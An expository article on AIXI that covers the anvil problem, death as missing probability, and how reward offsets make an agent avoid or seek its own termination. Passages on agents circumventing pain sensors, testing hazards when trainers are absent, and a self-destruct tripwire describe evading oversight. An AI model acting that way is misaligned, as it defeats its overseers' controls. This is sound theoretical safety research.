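# The anvil problem, the delusion box and self-modification: puzzles about idealized universal agents

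## AIXI and the assumption that the agent stands outside its world

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent with unlimited computing power that learns to act in any computable environment. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 by combining sequential decision theory, a framework for choosing actions when the probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, a method for predicting sequences when they are not. No algorithm can compute AIXI's choices, so it is of interest as an idealization. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, a claim that later work has qualified.

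AIXI's definition places the agent outside the world it acts on. Three puzzles arise when we imagine such an agent running on a physical machine inside that world. It might destroy its own hardware without foreseeing any loss (the anvil problem). It might prefer using a device that fakes its inputs over getting real results in the world (the delusion box). It might also rewrite its own program and end up with a worse program or a different goal (self-modification).

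### The loop of action and percept

The agent and its environment interact in cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward $r_k$. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history.

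Most work on reinforcement learning (learning from reward) assumes that the environment has a manageable set of states and that the current state is enough to predict the next. Hutter assumes neither, so anything in the past may matter. The whole history therefore serves as the state, and no history occurs twice in one lifetime.

The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can, but this doesn't specify its horizon, which is how far ahead it should look. In Hutter's example, the agent plays a series of chess games and receives a reward of 1 for each win and nothing in between. An agent that looked only one move ahead would play very badly, while one with a horizon much longer than a game would try to win as many games as possible. The simplest choice is a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles. A common alternative is an endless life with discounting, in which later rewards count for less and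 the discount factors have a finite sum.

If the agent knew the odds of every percept after every history, it could calculate its best action. It would start from the last cycle, find the best final action for each history that could lead there, and work backwards. At each of its own moves it would take the maximum over actions, and at each of the environment's moves the average over percepts. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax. It resembles a chess program's search, with chance in place of the opponent.

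### The universal prior and the formula

AIXI does not know the true probabilities of its percepts, so it starts with a prior over a hypothesis class, the set of environments to which it gives some probability. Hutter's class contains every environment that a computer program can generate. Each program $q$ runs on a universal Turing machine $U$, an abstract computer that can execute any program. The program reads the agent's actions and writes percepts. A program that is $\ell(q)$ bits long has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. With this universal prior, AIXI keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and favours the simple ones.

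Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the simplest version of the agent in one line. With $x_i$ for the percept $o_i r_i$ of cycle $i$, it comes to this:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q \in Q} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. $Q$ is the set of all programs that output exactly the percepts $x_1$ to $x_m$ when $U$ runs them with the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The last sum adds up their weights, which gives the (unnormalized) probability of those percepts under those actions. The square bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$. Each $\sum$ over an $x$ averages over the percepts the environment may send, each $\max$ picks the best action at that point, and $\arg\max$ returns the action instead of its value.

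AIXI has no separate rule for learning. The percepts up to cycle $k-1$ have already happened, so any program that would have output different percepts drops out of the last sum, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. Noisy environments need no special treatment, because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

This learning is fast in the number of observations it takes. Solomonoff proved that, for binary sequences, the universal prior's total expected squared prediction error over all time is at most roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$ times the length in bits of the shortest program for the true source. If that program is 100 bits long, the total is at most about 35, give or take a constant. Hutter extends the result to environments that respond to actions, but the guarantee covers only the percepts that follow actions the agent actually takes.

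### An example with two environments

In a simplified example, the agent acts for two cycles and in each chooses a left or a right lever, either of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. The hypothesis class contains only two environments. In environment A, the left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and the right lever with probability 1/4. In environment B, these probabilities are swapped. If A takes 2 bits to describe and B takes 3, their prior weights are 1/4 and 1/8, or 2/3 and 1/3 when rescaled to add up to 1.

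| Situation | Weight of A | Weight of B | Expected reward, left | Expected reward, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Left lever paid | 6/7 | 1/7 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Left lever did not pay | 2/5 | 3/5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The lower two rows come from Bayes' rule. If the left lever does not pay, A's weight shrinks to 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 and B's to 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, a ratio of 2 to 3.

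To choose its first action, the agent calculates the expected total reward through the final pull. The left lever pays on the first pull with probability 7/12. If it pays, the agent will pull left again, with an expected reward of 0.68; if not, it will switch to the right lever, with an expected reward of 0.55. The expected total for starting on the left is therefore 29/24, or about 1.21. Starting on the right gives 25/24, or about 1.04, so the agent pulls left. If that pull pays nothing, the weights move to 2/5 and 3/5, and the agent pulls right next.

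An agent that committed beforehand to pulling left twice would expect only 1.17. The small difference is the value of seeing the first percept before choosing the second action, and the formula alternates maxima and averages to account for this value. AIXI makes the same calculation over infinitely many environments.

### Why the probabilities fall short of one

The full class has a complication that the levers lack. Some programs write a few percepts and then go on computing for ever without writing another. Such a program lends its weight to the history so far and to no continuation of it, and some probability goes missing. The mathematical name for an assignment of this kind is a semimeasure. It is a function $\nu$ on finite strings with

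$$\nu(x) \;\ge\; \sum_a \nu(xa),$$

where $xa$ is the string $x$ followed by the symbol $a$. An ordinary probability measure would have an equals sign here.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a small example with strings of zeros and ones. The empty string has the value 1, and every longer string of length $n$ has the value $2^{-n-1}$. The strings "0" and "1" get 1/4 each, so half of the probability is lost at the first symbol. Nothing more is lost after that. For example, "00" and "01" get 1/8 each, which adds up to the 1/4 of "0".

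The faulty programs cannot be removed in advance because, as Wyeth and Hutter point out, no algorithm can tell which programs define proper probability measures. The mixture therefore has to keep them all. Solomonoff normalization rescales the predictions at every step so that they add up to 1, but the rescaled prior is harder to compute than the original. The missing probability can be interpreted as the agent's death or merely as a gap in its knowledge, and the mathematics does not determine which interpretation is correct.

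### How far from computable AIXI is

"Harder to compute" has an exact meaning, because there are degrees of incomputability. A quantity is lower semicomputable if some program can print a series of rising estimates that converge to it. Each estimate is a lower bound on the true value, though nobody can say how far below it is. The universal prior is lower semicomputable because one can run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight to the total once it produces the history in question.

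A quantity is limit-computable if some program prints estimates that converge to it, though they may rise and fall along the way. One can stop the program at any time and take its current estimate, but cannot know how accurate it is. An ordinary computer cannot even approach a quantity that is not limit-computable. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argued that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit-computable, since otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practice.

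Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that AIXI is not computable. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's policy. Then there would be a computable environment that gives a reward of 0 for as long as the agent follows that policy, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the first departure from it. Because this environment is computable, it has some prior weight $w > 0$. When AIXI acts in it, AIXI's predictions along its own path converge to the truth, so the reward it expects from following its policy falls towards 0. But the environment loses none of its weight, because every percept has matched it. Departing from the policy is therefore always worth at least $w$, which eventually exceeds what AIXI expects from continuing. The policy is then not optimal, which contradicts AIXI's definition.

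AIXI is not limit-computable, although Hutter still described it that way in 2012. Leike and Hutter corrected this in 2015 and gave two reasons. First, finding out that two actions have exactly the same value is harder than comparing unequal values, even though it does not matter which of the tied actions the agent takes. Second, the original definition for an endless life counts only the rewards in histories that never stop, which makes AIXI even harder to compute. An agent that accepts a value within some small margin of the best, and counts every reward it receives, is limit-computable.

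These levels matter for the puzzles because AIXI's hypotheses sit lower on the scale than AIXI does. Its class contains the lower semicomputable environments, and a deterministic environment of that kind is computable outright, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, observe. A world that had to work out AIXI's exact actions in order to run would not be in the class. So AIXI, which can entertain any computable physics, has no hypothesis in which a machine somewhere in the world is computing AIXI. (One later line of work removes the mismatch with reflective oracles, devices that answer questions about programs that may call the same device.)

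### AIXItl

Hutter also defined AIXItl, a variant of AIXI that a computer could in principle run. It considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per cycle. These programs are candidate policies, not environments, and each outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. Without a check, the program with the most inflated estimate would always be chosen, so AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate their value. In each cycle it runs these programs, sets the estimate of any program that exceeds $t$ steps to zero, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

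The computation time per cycle is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. If $l$ is just 50 bits, about six characters of text, there are about $10^{15}$ possible programs. The initial search through proofs takes far longer, because its duration grows exponentially with proof length and the proofs are typically much longer than the programs. Hutter also concedes that AIXItl matches or beats only programs that can justify their choices. It excludes any program that acts well but has no short proof that it doesn't overestimate its expected reward.

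### Three assumptions

Dualism is the assumption that the agent's computation lies outside the environment and that nothing in the environment can change it. Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines that exchange symbols over shared tapes. Each also has a private work tape that the other can neither read nor write. Wyeth and Hutter call such an agent a Cartesian dualist and mention the usual comparison with a video game player, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating him. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls such agents "decoupled". The assumption enters AIXI's formula through the later maxima. Maximizing over $a_{k+1}$ to $a_m$ assumes that in every future cycle AIXI will still be there to choose by the same rule, and that the action it picks will be the one sent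 to the environment.

The second assumption is that utility is percept-based, meaning the agent's score depends only on the percepts it receives. The square bracket in the formula contains only rewards, so two worlds that send the same percepts are worth the same to AIXI, however much they differ otherwise. Replacing the reward with some other function of the observations would not change this.

The third is incomputability, and AIXItl gives up only this one. It still exchanges symbols with its environment from the outside and ranks policies by expected reward. Some mismatch also remains between the agent and the things it reasons about, because AIXItl needs far more than $t$ steps per cycle and so would exceed the time limit it sets for every program it runs.

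## The anvil problem: would AIXI destroy its own hardware?

The anvil problem began as a blog comment. Under "Qualitatively Confused", a post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a reader remarked that with enough computing time we could build a working AI using AIXItl. Yudkowsky replied that this was false, and that both AIXI and AIXItl would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens", because neither can conceive of an outside event that changes its own computation. Fox's online reference entry, *Anvil Problem*, dates the comment to 15 March 2008. Roman Yampolskiy and Fox took up the argument in a 2012 book chapter, writing that AIXI would not care about an anvil about to fall on its head.

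Yudkowsky needed only a sentence or two for the argument. With the intermediate steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. None of AIXI's hypotheses includes AIXI's own computation among the things in the world.
2. AIXI therefore cannot represent an event that stops or alters its computation. It plans as though it will go on choosing by the same rule in every later cycle.
3. So it treats the crushing of its hardware as one more action with an uncertain result, and it expects to recover if the result is bad.
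4. Some of its hypotheses predict a large reward after the anvil falls.
5. When the possible gain is large and a mistake is cheap, an action is worth trying even if the gain is unlikely.
6. Sooner or later, then, AIXI drops the anvil, and that is the end of it.

AIXI's definition leaves AIXI out of its own hypotheses, but it does not state that AIXI expects to recover from a bad result. Yudkowsky supported this step with the remark that the mathematics of AIXI assumes the agent can always regain what it loses. That is true only of some theorems about AIXI's performance, which are limited to environments where the agent can recover from mistakes. AIXI's hypotheses cover every computable environment, including those with traps. In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, the player can push crates but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A short program can simulate Sokoban,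 and AIXI can learn from the game that some losses are permanent. Whether AIXI would expect a permanent loss from the anvil depends on the probabilities it assigns.

### What a belief in permanent loss changes

Suppose an agent has 100 steps left to live and a job that earns it a reward of 0.5 per step. It assigns probability $p$ to the hypothesis that dropping the anvil will earn it 1 per step instead, for all 100 steps. If the hypothesis is wrong, the agent gets nothing in the step when the anvil falls. Whether it drops the anvil then depends on what it expects after that step.

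An agent that understands the danger knows that it will get zero reward forever if it guesses wrong. Dropping the anvil is then worth $100p$ and keeping the job is worth 50, so the agent drops the anvil only if $p$ is greater than 0.5.

Now take an agent that thinks a wrong guess would cost it a single step, after which it would go back to work for the other 99. It drops the anvil if

$$100p + 49.5(1-p) > 50,$$

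which comes to $p > 1/101$, or about 0.01. Both agents want the same thing and calculate in the same way. Without the belief that the loss would be permanent, a 1 in 100 chance of a better wage is enough to justify the experiment, where an even chance was not. The gap widens with the length of the agent's life. With 1,000 steps left, the threshold for the mistaken agent falls to about 1 in 1,000, while that of the other agent stays at 0.5.

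An agent can also be unsure. Let $d$ be the probability it gives to permanent loss if the hypothesis about the reward is wrong. The condition becomes $100p + 49.5(1-d)(1-p) > 50$, with these results:

| Probability of permanent loss after a wrong guess ($d$) | The agent drops the anvil if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

Even a 10% belief in permanent loss raises the threshold tenfold. The agent only has to give significant probability to a long run of zero rewards, which doesn't require a concept of death.

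The calculation also shows that "just to see what happens" misdescribes AIXI. Its formula has no term for curiosity, and it values information only for the extra reward from better choices, as in the example with the two levers. If $p$ is 0.005, even the agent that thinks a mistake would lose it one step stays at its job, however little it knows about anvils. Yudkowsky gives a more accurate description in brackets in his comment, writing that AIXI would be testing a hypothesis that predicts a reward.

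How large would $p$ and $d$ be for AIXI? Under the universal prior, a program with the special clause "after the anvil falls, pay 1 forever" is longer than a program without one, and so has less weight. But a program with the clause "after the anvil falls, pay 0 forever" is about equally long. Suppose each of the two has probability $q$ and all the remaining probability goes to the loss of one step. Dropping the anvil is then worth

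$$100q + 49.5(1-2q) = 49.5 + q,$$

which can never exceed 50. The hope and the fear almost cancel, and the agent keeps working. An agent whose job paid only 0.4 would drop the anvil once $q$ passed about 0.02, because it would have more to gain than to lose. The symmetry is only rough, since the choice of universal Turing machine can make either clause shorter, and some priors make AIXI too fearful to explore at all. Still, the mere existence of hypotheses that reward the anvil doesn't settle what AIXI will do. For Yudkowsky's conclusion to follow, they must outweigh the hypotheses that punish it.

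### Bensinger's charge of immortalism

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argued that the hypotheses that predict harm from the anvil would have too little weight. The piece is a dialogue between Bensinger, speaking for Yudkowsky's views and some of his own, and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. He calls the fault "immortalism", meaning that AIXI assumes its experiences will continue whatever happens to its body. Its past would determine what it expects to experience after the anvil falls. It will probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory if it has spent its life in one, and it may expect a clearer view without its camera lens if it has noticed grit on the lens.

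Xia suggests adding programs that halt to the hypothesis class, so that AIXI can predict an end to its percepts. Bensinger answers that AIXI would never favour such a program. To halt when the anvil lands, the shortest program that has correctly output AIXI's percepts so far would need an extra instruction. The halting version is therefore longer and starts with less weight. The two versions have made identical predictions so far, and AIXI has never experienced a halt that would distinguish them, so the original still has more weight when AIXI picks up the anvil. Bensinger argues that a special "DEATH" symbol wouldn't help either, because for any program that outputs the record so far and then DEATH forever, some shorter program outputs the same record and then more of the same.

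Xia objects that a Solomonoff predictor can predict an ending. After the numbers 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, one of its leading predictions should be 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger replies that AIXI's experience before it jumps off a cliff would be a complicated record, nothing like a countdown. In that record, every run of zeros has so far been followed by a one, and every punishment has ended. He compares AIXI to a person whose toaster has burned and cut them several times in one morning, but who still won't conclude that the universe will end the next time they try to make toast.

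The argument establishes less than it seems to. A hypothesis that is not the favourite can still affect the decision. If the halting program is 3 bits longer than its rival, it has an eighth of the rival's weight, which in the example would raise the threshold about tenfold. If it is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth and offers almost no protection. Bensinger's argument ranks the programs but does not measure the distance between them. In addition, AIXI's class already contains programs that stop producing percepts without any halt instruction, as Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on the two 2025 papers, pointed out under the dialogue. (What their missing probability means is a question of its own.)

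Bensinger also assumes that a program that ends is always a simpler, continuing program with an ending added. The commenter Cyan disputed this. Suppose the shortest program consistent with AIXI's experience simulates the laboratory, including the camera and the cable that carries its signal. In this simulation, an anvil crushes the camera as it would crush anything else, and the signal stops. To keep producing pictures, the program would need a clause that exempts this camera from the laws of physics, and that clause would make the program longer. Another commenter, itaibn0, answered that every serious hypothesis has to single out this camera anyway, because it must send AIXI the data from this camera only. That is true, but a program that already locates the camera needs no extra bits to let it break.

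Which program is shorter therefore depends on what AIXI has learned. If AIXI has never seen anything break, Bensinger's ranking is plausible. If it has watched many objects break and found a compact physics that explains them all, the ranking may be reversed. However, a program that simulates this physics would predict a dark picture and no reward rather than a halt.

### Death as a blank screen

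Three researchers who work on AIXI commented on a draft, and Bensinger posted their comments without their names. One of them argued that, for an agent choosing what to do, there is no real distinction between an end to all observations and an endless repetition of one observation, such as "black" or "nothing", with a fixed reward. AIXI can represent the endless repetition because a computable environment can produce it.

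The job example supports this. An agent that expects to be dead for the remaining 99 steps has the same threshold of 0.5 as one that expects to sit in front of a black screen for 99 steps with zero reward, because only the total reward enters the calculation. The reply works only if the blank percept comes with the right reward. The specialist mentions the worst possible reward and a neutral one, and these can lead to different choices. If the black screen gave a reward of 0.5 per step, the agent would lose almost nothing by breaking its camera.

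So AIXI can represent something that works like death. Bensinger's objection to a special death symbol would apply to this hypothesis too, because AIXI would not assign it a high probability without relevant experience. The specialist accepted that AIXI might drop the anvil before learning that doing so was bad, but added that this is true of any learner, including humans, and has nothing to do with knowing one's own algorithm. As an example, Cyan said that his or her own children would have killed or maimed themselves long ago if their parents had not watched them.

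Bensinger answers such comparisons by distinguishing ignorance from bias. A toddler who plays with an anvil lacks data and will grow out of it. AIXI, in his view, starts from a prior that rules out the truth, so more data might never correct it. He points out that people who see others die, suffer brain damage or take drugs can conclude that the same things could happen to them. AIXI cannot reason this way, because none of its hypotheses contains an AIXI. Even if it watched an anvil crush an identical machine, its own percepts would continue, and it would have no direct reason to apply the lesson to itself.

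Itaibn0 proposed a case that tests this claim. Suppose AIXI runs on several machines in different places that share all their data. Whenever a machine is destroyed, AIXI can no longer see or act in that place. After losing a few machines, AIXI has observed that when one is smashed, its camera goes dark and its motor stops working. The simplest rule that fits these losses also applies to the last machine. AIXI can learn this rule without any concept of itself, because each loss is partial and it survives to record the result. A robot with a single computer could learn something similar from a broken camera or a cut cable.

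*Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?*, a follow-up post, reaches a similar middle position. It grants that agents like AIXI cannot identify themselves with the computer running their code, but holds that they could learn to defend themselves in certain circumstances. Another of the anonymous specialists was more optimistic, arguing that an AIXI with a body could observe parts of that body and build a model good enough for thinking about changes to itself, even though it could never model itself perfectly. This specialist estimated that AIXI assigns a prior probability of about $2^{-K(t)}$ to dying at step $t$, where $K(t)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs the number $t$. The specialist thought suitable experience could bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1, but this still needed a formal proof or disproof.

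Bensinger also worries that even if AIXI learned that its body was useful, it might believe it could affect the world some other way once the body was gone. It might expect, for example, to lift heavier objects without a clumsy robot arm in the way. He compares this to people who accept that partial brain damage harms the mind but believe that destroying the whole brain frees it. AIXI can entertain this hypothesis, but if every earlier loss of hardware made things worse, a program in which the last loss makes things better needs extra bits to encode the exception. Bensinger's argument that halting programs need extra bits therefore applies to his own example too.

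### Training AIXI to fear the anvil

All of this assumes that AIXI survives long enough to learn. Xia answers that engineers can train it with rewards, much as pain trains an animal. They lower the reward a little when AIXI starts to lift the anvil over its head, and raise it when AIXI moves away from the rim of a volcano. AIXI then avoids these dangers without any theory of what would happen to it. The engineers don't have to explain to AIXI what its body is, because they can attach sensors to the body that lower the reward.

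Bensinger first objects that some dangers give no warning. Engineers can teach a robot that does medical research to stay away from cliffs, but a robot that rescues climbers has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement is fatal. Xia then proposes a long period of training under controlled conditions, with damage that is only just safe, such as a magnet on a fuse that makes one arm slow down. Bensinger raises three problems with this plan:

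- AIXI would learn which things its trainers consider deadly, and these may differ from the things that are deadly. If the trainers overlook an unusual hazard, AIXI will predict that they won't punish it.
- The punishments in training are small and brief. If AIXI suspects that there is a huge reward at the bottom of the cliff, they may not be enough to deter it.
- AIXI will notice that a trainer's hand moves towards the button before each punishment. It can infer that the edge of the cliff is painless when nobody is there, and if it tests this, it will find that it was right.

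In the job example, one agent thinks a wrong guess loses it one step. Suppose training leads it to expect an extra penalty of 1 for a wrong guess, which is two steps' wages. Its threshold rises only from 0.01 to 0.03. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would take a penalty of 49.5, which is everything the agent could earn in its remaining 99 steps. Bensinger also says, without giving numbers, that the punishment may have to be about as large as all of AIXI's future reward, and that avoiding it might then dominate everything AIXI does.

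These objections are strong if pain has to replace knowledge of the danger permanently, but weaker if it only has to keep AIXI alive while it learns. Pain protects people in a similar way. Children avoid hot stoves before they know what a burn does to the body, and people born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, even though they know they can die. The trainer's hand is also less of a problem if the signal comes from sensors in the body, which are there whether or not anyone is watching. But a sufficiently capable agent could look for ways around the sensors too. Wyeth, who is generally sympathetic to AIXI, concedes that an AIXI powerful enough to plan around its pain signals would probably destroy itself eventually.

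Xia has two more drastic proposals. The first is to delete every hypothesis in which good rewards continue after signs of imminent death. Bensinger replies that the engineers would have to list in advance every sequence of camera images that AIXI might see just before it died. The second is to start AIXI's life in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if it loses its body. This would create the long run of bad rewards that the job example calls for, but through a false belief. If the belief made AIXI too cautious ever to test it, Bensinger thinks the caution would probably distort its other judgments as well. If AIXI did test the belief, it would learn that the hell was a trick and could go back to expecting something else after the anvil.

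### Believers in the soul and the burden of proof

Hutter has never accepted that AIXI would drop the anvil. According to Wyeth, he points out that people historically believed in an immaterial soul and mostly got along fine. In a comment under Bensinger's dialogue, Wyeth also summarizes how Hutter thinks AIXI would manage. An agent with a camera can watch itself act, just as a person writing on paper can see the hand holding the pen and read the words it writes. AIXI would find patterns in the visible results of its actions and form a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores the actions.

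People who believed in souls have survived, but AIXI may lack what kept them alive, which included pain, an inherited fear of heights and attentive parents. Commenters under the dialogue disagreed about how much believers had relied on their doctrine. One noted that most religions with a heaven forbid suicide, which suggests that the doctrine alone did not give people enough reason to stay alive. Another replied that religious people also wear helmets and go to hospital, and do far more to stay alive than a ban on suicide requires, because they hold an unspoken belief that death is bad. Either way, people had safeguards that did not come from their theory of the mind. AIXI would have to get its safeguards from its designers or learn them from its percepts.

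Wyeth is more cautious than Hutter. He agrees that we cannot assume AIXI would learn to protect itself, but points out that this does not prove it would destroy itself. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on how much weight the universal prior, after realistic experience, would give to a reward after the anvil or to a permanent loss, and neither he nor Bensinger calculates this. Wyeth suggests that an approximation of AIXI might even conclude that its hardware was running a program that pursued the same rewards, and would then defend that hardware as it would an ally. He does not claim this is guaranteed, and because he thinks ordinary AIXI may fail, he has proposed a modified version that recalculates its own past actions.

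## Death as missing probability

AIXI's probabilities for its next percept can add up to less than 1, because some programs in its class stop outputting percepts. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proposed interpreting the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. If they are right, AIXI could represent its own death from the start, and the anvil argument needs at least one correction.

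### Two definitions of death

The measure loss is the amount by which the probabilities fall short. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, an environment $\nu$ has the measure loss

$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid ha),$$

where the sum runs over all percepts $e$. If $\nu$ gives one percept a probability of 0.7, another 0.2 and the rest nothing, the loss is 0.1. Martin and colleagues say that an agent dies when the environment returns no percept, so the measure loss is the probability of death at that step. This fits the definition of a policy, which needs a history ending in a percept before it can give an action. If no percept arrives, the agent never acts again.

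One could also model death as a death-state, a trap in which the agent receives the same percept at every later step, whatever it does. Of the observation and reward in that percept, only the reward affects the agent's choices.

The two definitions are equivalent if death gives a reward of 0. Any environment with missing probability can be changed into one whose probabilities add up to 1 by adding a new percept with a reward of 0. This percept gets exactly the missing probability and repeats forever once it has appeared. Theorem 5 of the paper states that every policy has the same value in the new environment as in the old one. The proof splits the expected reward into steps before death, which have the same probabilities and rewards in both environments, and steps after it, which contribute 0. An agent that maximizes value will therefore behave the same way in both environments.

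One of the anonymous specialists who commented on Bensinger's dialogue had already compared death to an endless blank screen. The theorem shows that the reward accompanying this screen must be 0, even though nobody chose that number as the value of death.

The result also depends on counting the rewards that the agent receives before it dies. Leike and Hutter give an example with two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The second gives a tiny reward, and then the environment continues forever with no further reward. Hutter's original definition of value for an endless life counts only histories that never end, so the first action has value 0 and the agent prefers the second. If the first action led to a death-state instead of ending the environment, the agent would prefer it under the same definition, and the equivalence would fail. Martin and colleagues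 use the later definition, which counts every reward received.

### Why the zero point matters

Suppose an agent knows its environment and has 100 steps left, each of which gives a reward of 0.2. It also has a button that would kill it at once. Staying alive gives a total reward of 20 and pressing the button gives 0, so the agent doesn't press it. If we subtract 1 from every reward, each step gives −0.8 and staying alive gives a total of −80. Pressing the button still gives 0, so the agent now presses it.

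Martin and colleagues prove both halves of this in general for an agent that knows the true environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death (Theorem 7). The proof assumes that some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes such a deadly action whenever one is available (Theorem 8).

This is odd because shifting every reward by the same amount normally doesn't change which policies an agent prefers. In an environment that cannot end, subtracting 1 from each of 100 rewards lowers the value of every policy by 100, so their order stays the same. If the environment can end, the subtraction lowers a policy's value by 1 for each step the agent expects to live through, so the policies that end soonest lose least. This happens because death has an implicit reward of 0, which the subtraction leaves unchanged.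 If the designers write death into the environment as an explicit percept and lower its reward too, dying at the start gives a total reward of -100, and the agent prefers a life with a total of -80.

Death is therefore the worst possible outcome for the agent when rewards lie between 0 and 1, as they usually do, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0.

Keeping rewards at or above 0 does not make an agent careful in general, because Theorem 7 applies only when death is certain. Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance* describes a "perilous" environment with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3, so the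 agent chooses the safe action. Subtracting 1 from both rewards makes them 0 and 1, which changes these values to 0 and 1/3. The agent then chooses the risky action and faces a 1/2 chance of death at every step, even though neither reward is negative.

The zero point also matters for the plan to train AIXI with punishments. If the trainers give AIXI a negative reward whenever it lifts the anvil, and it comes to expect many such punishments, it has an incentive to end its percepts. The trainers would therefore have to punish it with small rewards rather than negative ones.

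Martin and colleagues suggest using this effect as a tripwire. Designers could give an agent negative rewards so that it destroys itself once it is competent enough to find a way, and before it can improve itself to a dangerous level. Unlike other tripwires, this one has no explicit condition for a clever agent to get around. Martin and colleagues call the idea tentative and concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk. Another difficulty is that the agent has to believe that some action will end its percepts, and it cannot learn this by trying.

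### What survival teaches

AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to estimate the risk of death from experience. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses, which it weights equally and which differ only in the risk of death. Under the safe hypothesis it never dies, and under the risky one it has a 10% chance of dying at each step. Each step it survives multiplies the weight of the risky hypothesis, relative to the safe one, by 0.9.

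| Steps survived | Weight of the risky hypothesis | Estimated risk at the next step | Survivors per 1,000 agents if the world is risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 2.6% | 349 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 1.1% | 122 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.05% | 5 |

After surviving 20 steps, AIXI estimates the risk at about 1% whether the true risk is 0 or 10%. Only AIXI's own death could have favoured the risky hypothesis, and AIXI cannot learn from its own death.

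AIXI reasons correctly here. If 1,000 agents start in each world, 1,122 are still alive after 20 steps, and 122 of them, or 11%, are in the risky world. The agents' estimate of 11% is therefore right on average across the survivors, but the 122 in the risky world face a risk nine times as high as they think.

The error can change what these agents do. Suppose the risky job gives a reward of 0.3 per step and is the only one available for the first 20 steps. Then, with 100 steps left, a safe job with a reward of 0.2 per step becomes available. An agent that knew about the 10% risk would expect a total of only 2.7 from staying and 20 from switching, so it would switch. AIXI, having survived, expects about 27 from staying, so it stays.

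Martin and colleagues prove the general version by comparing the true, risky environment with its normalized counterpart, in which no probability is missing. Both environments give each percept the same probability if AIXI survives to receive one, and they differ only in the probability that it survives. The weight of the true environment relative to the normalized one therefore never rises, and it falls whenever AIXI survives a real risk (Theorem 10). In a computable environment, AIXI's estimate of the risk tends to 0 along the history it lives through (Theorem 11). If the true risk stays at 10%, almost no agent lives long enough to get near this limit, but most of the fall in the estimate comes early, as the table shows.

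These theorems reveal a problem with training a machine through near misses. If each exercise carries a real chance of destroying the machine, a machine that survives them all will treat its survival as evidence that it was never in danger. Pain might still keep it away from the anvil, but its estimate of the chance of death would have fallen instead of rising.

They also limit a suggestion made in the discussion of Bensinger's dialogue, where a specialist thought that suitable experience could bring the probability AIXI assigns to dying arbitrarily close to 1. This may be possible at particular moments, but it cannot keep happening to an agent that goes on living. If a world fully determines AIXI's percepts and its risk-free version has a 100-bit description, the bound in the proof of Theorem 11 implies that the squares of AIXI's estimated risks of death add up to at most about 69 over its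 whole life. AIXI can therefore survive fewer than 280 steps at which it estimates that risk to be at least 1/2.

### Living forever without being immortal

Martin and colleagues add that AIXI "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". Their example is an agent that can stay on safe ground, which never kills it, or jump off a cliff, which always does.

Suppose AIXI receives a reward of 0.2 per step if it stays on the ground. It gives equal weight to two hypotheses: that jumping off a cliff is deadly, and that jumping is harmless and leads to a reward of 0.3 per step from then on. Jumping therefore has an expected reward of 0.15 per remaining step, so AIXI stays. Both hypotheses predict the same percepts for an agent that stays, so neither gains weight. After a million steps, AIXI is sure that it will survive the next one because it knows that it will not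 jump, but it still gives the cliff a 50% chance of being deadly. It would become convinced that it is immortal only if it took real risks and survived them.

An anvil that AIXI has never dropped is like this cliff. Safe experience elsewhere neither lowers nor raises the probability of death that AIXI assigns to dropping it.

### Death or ignorance

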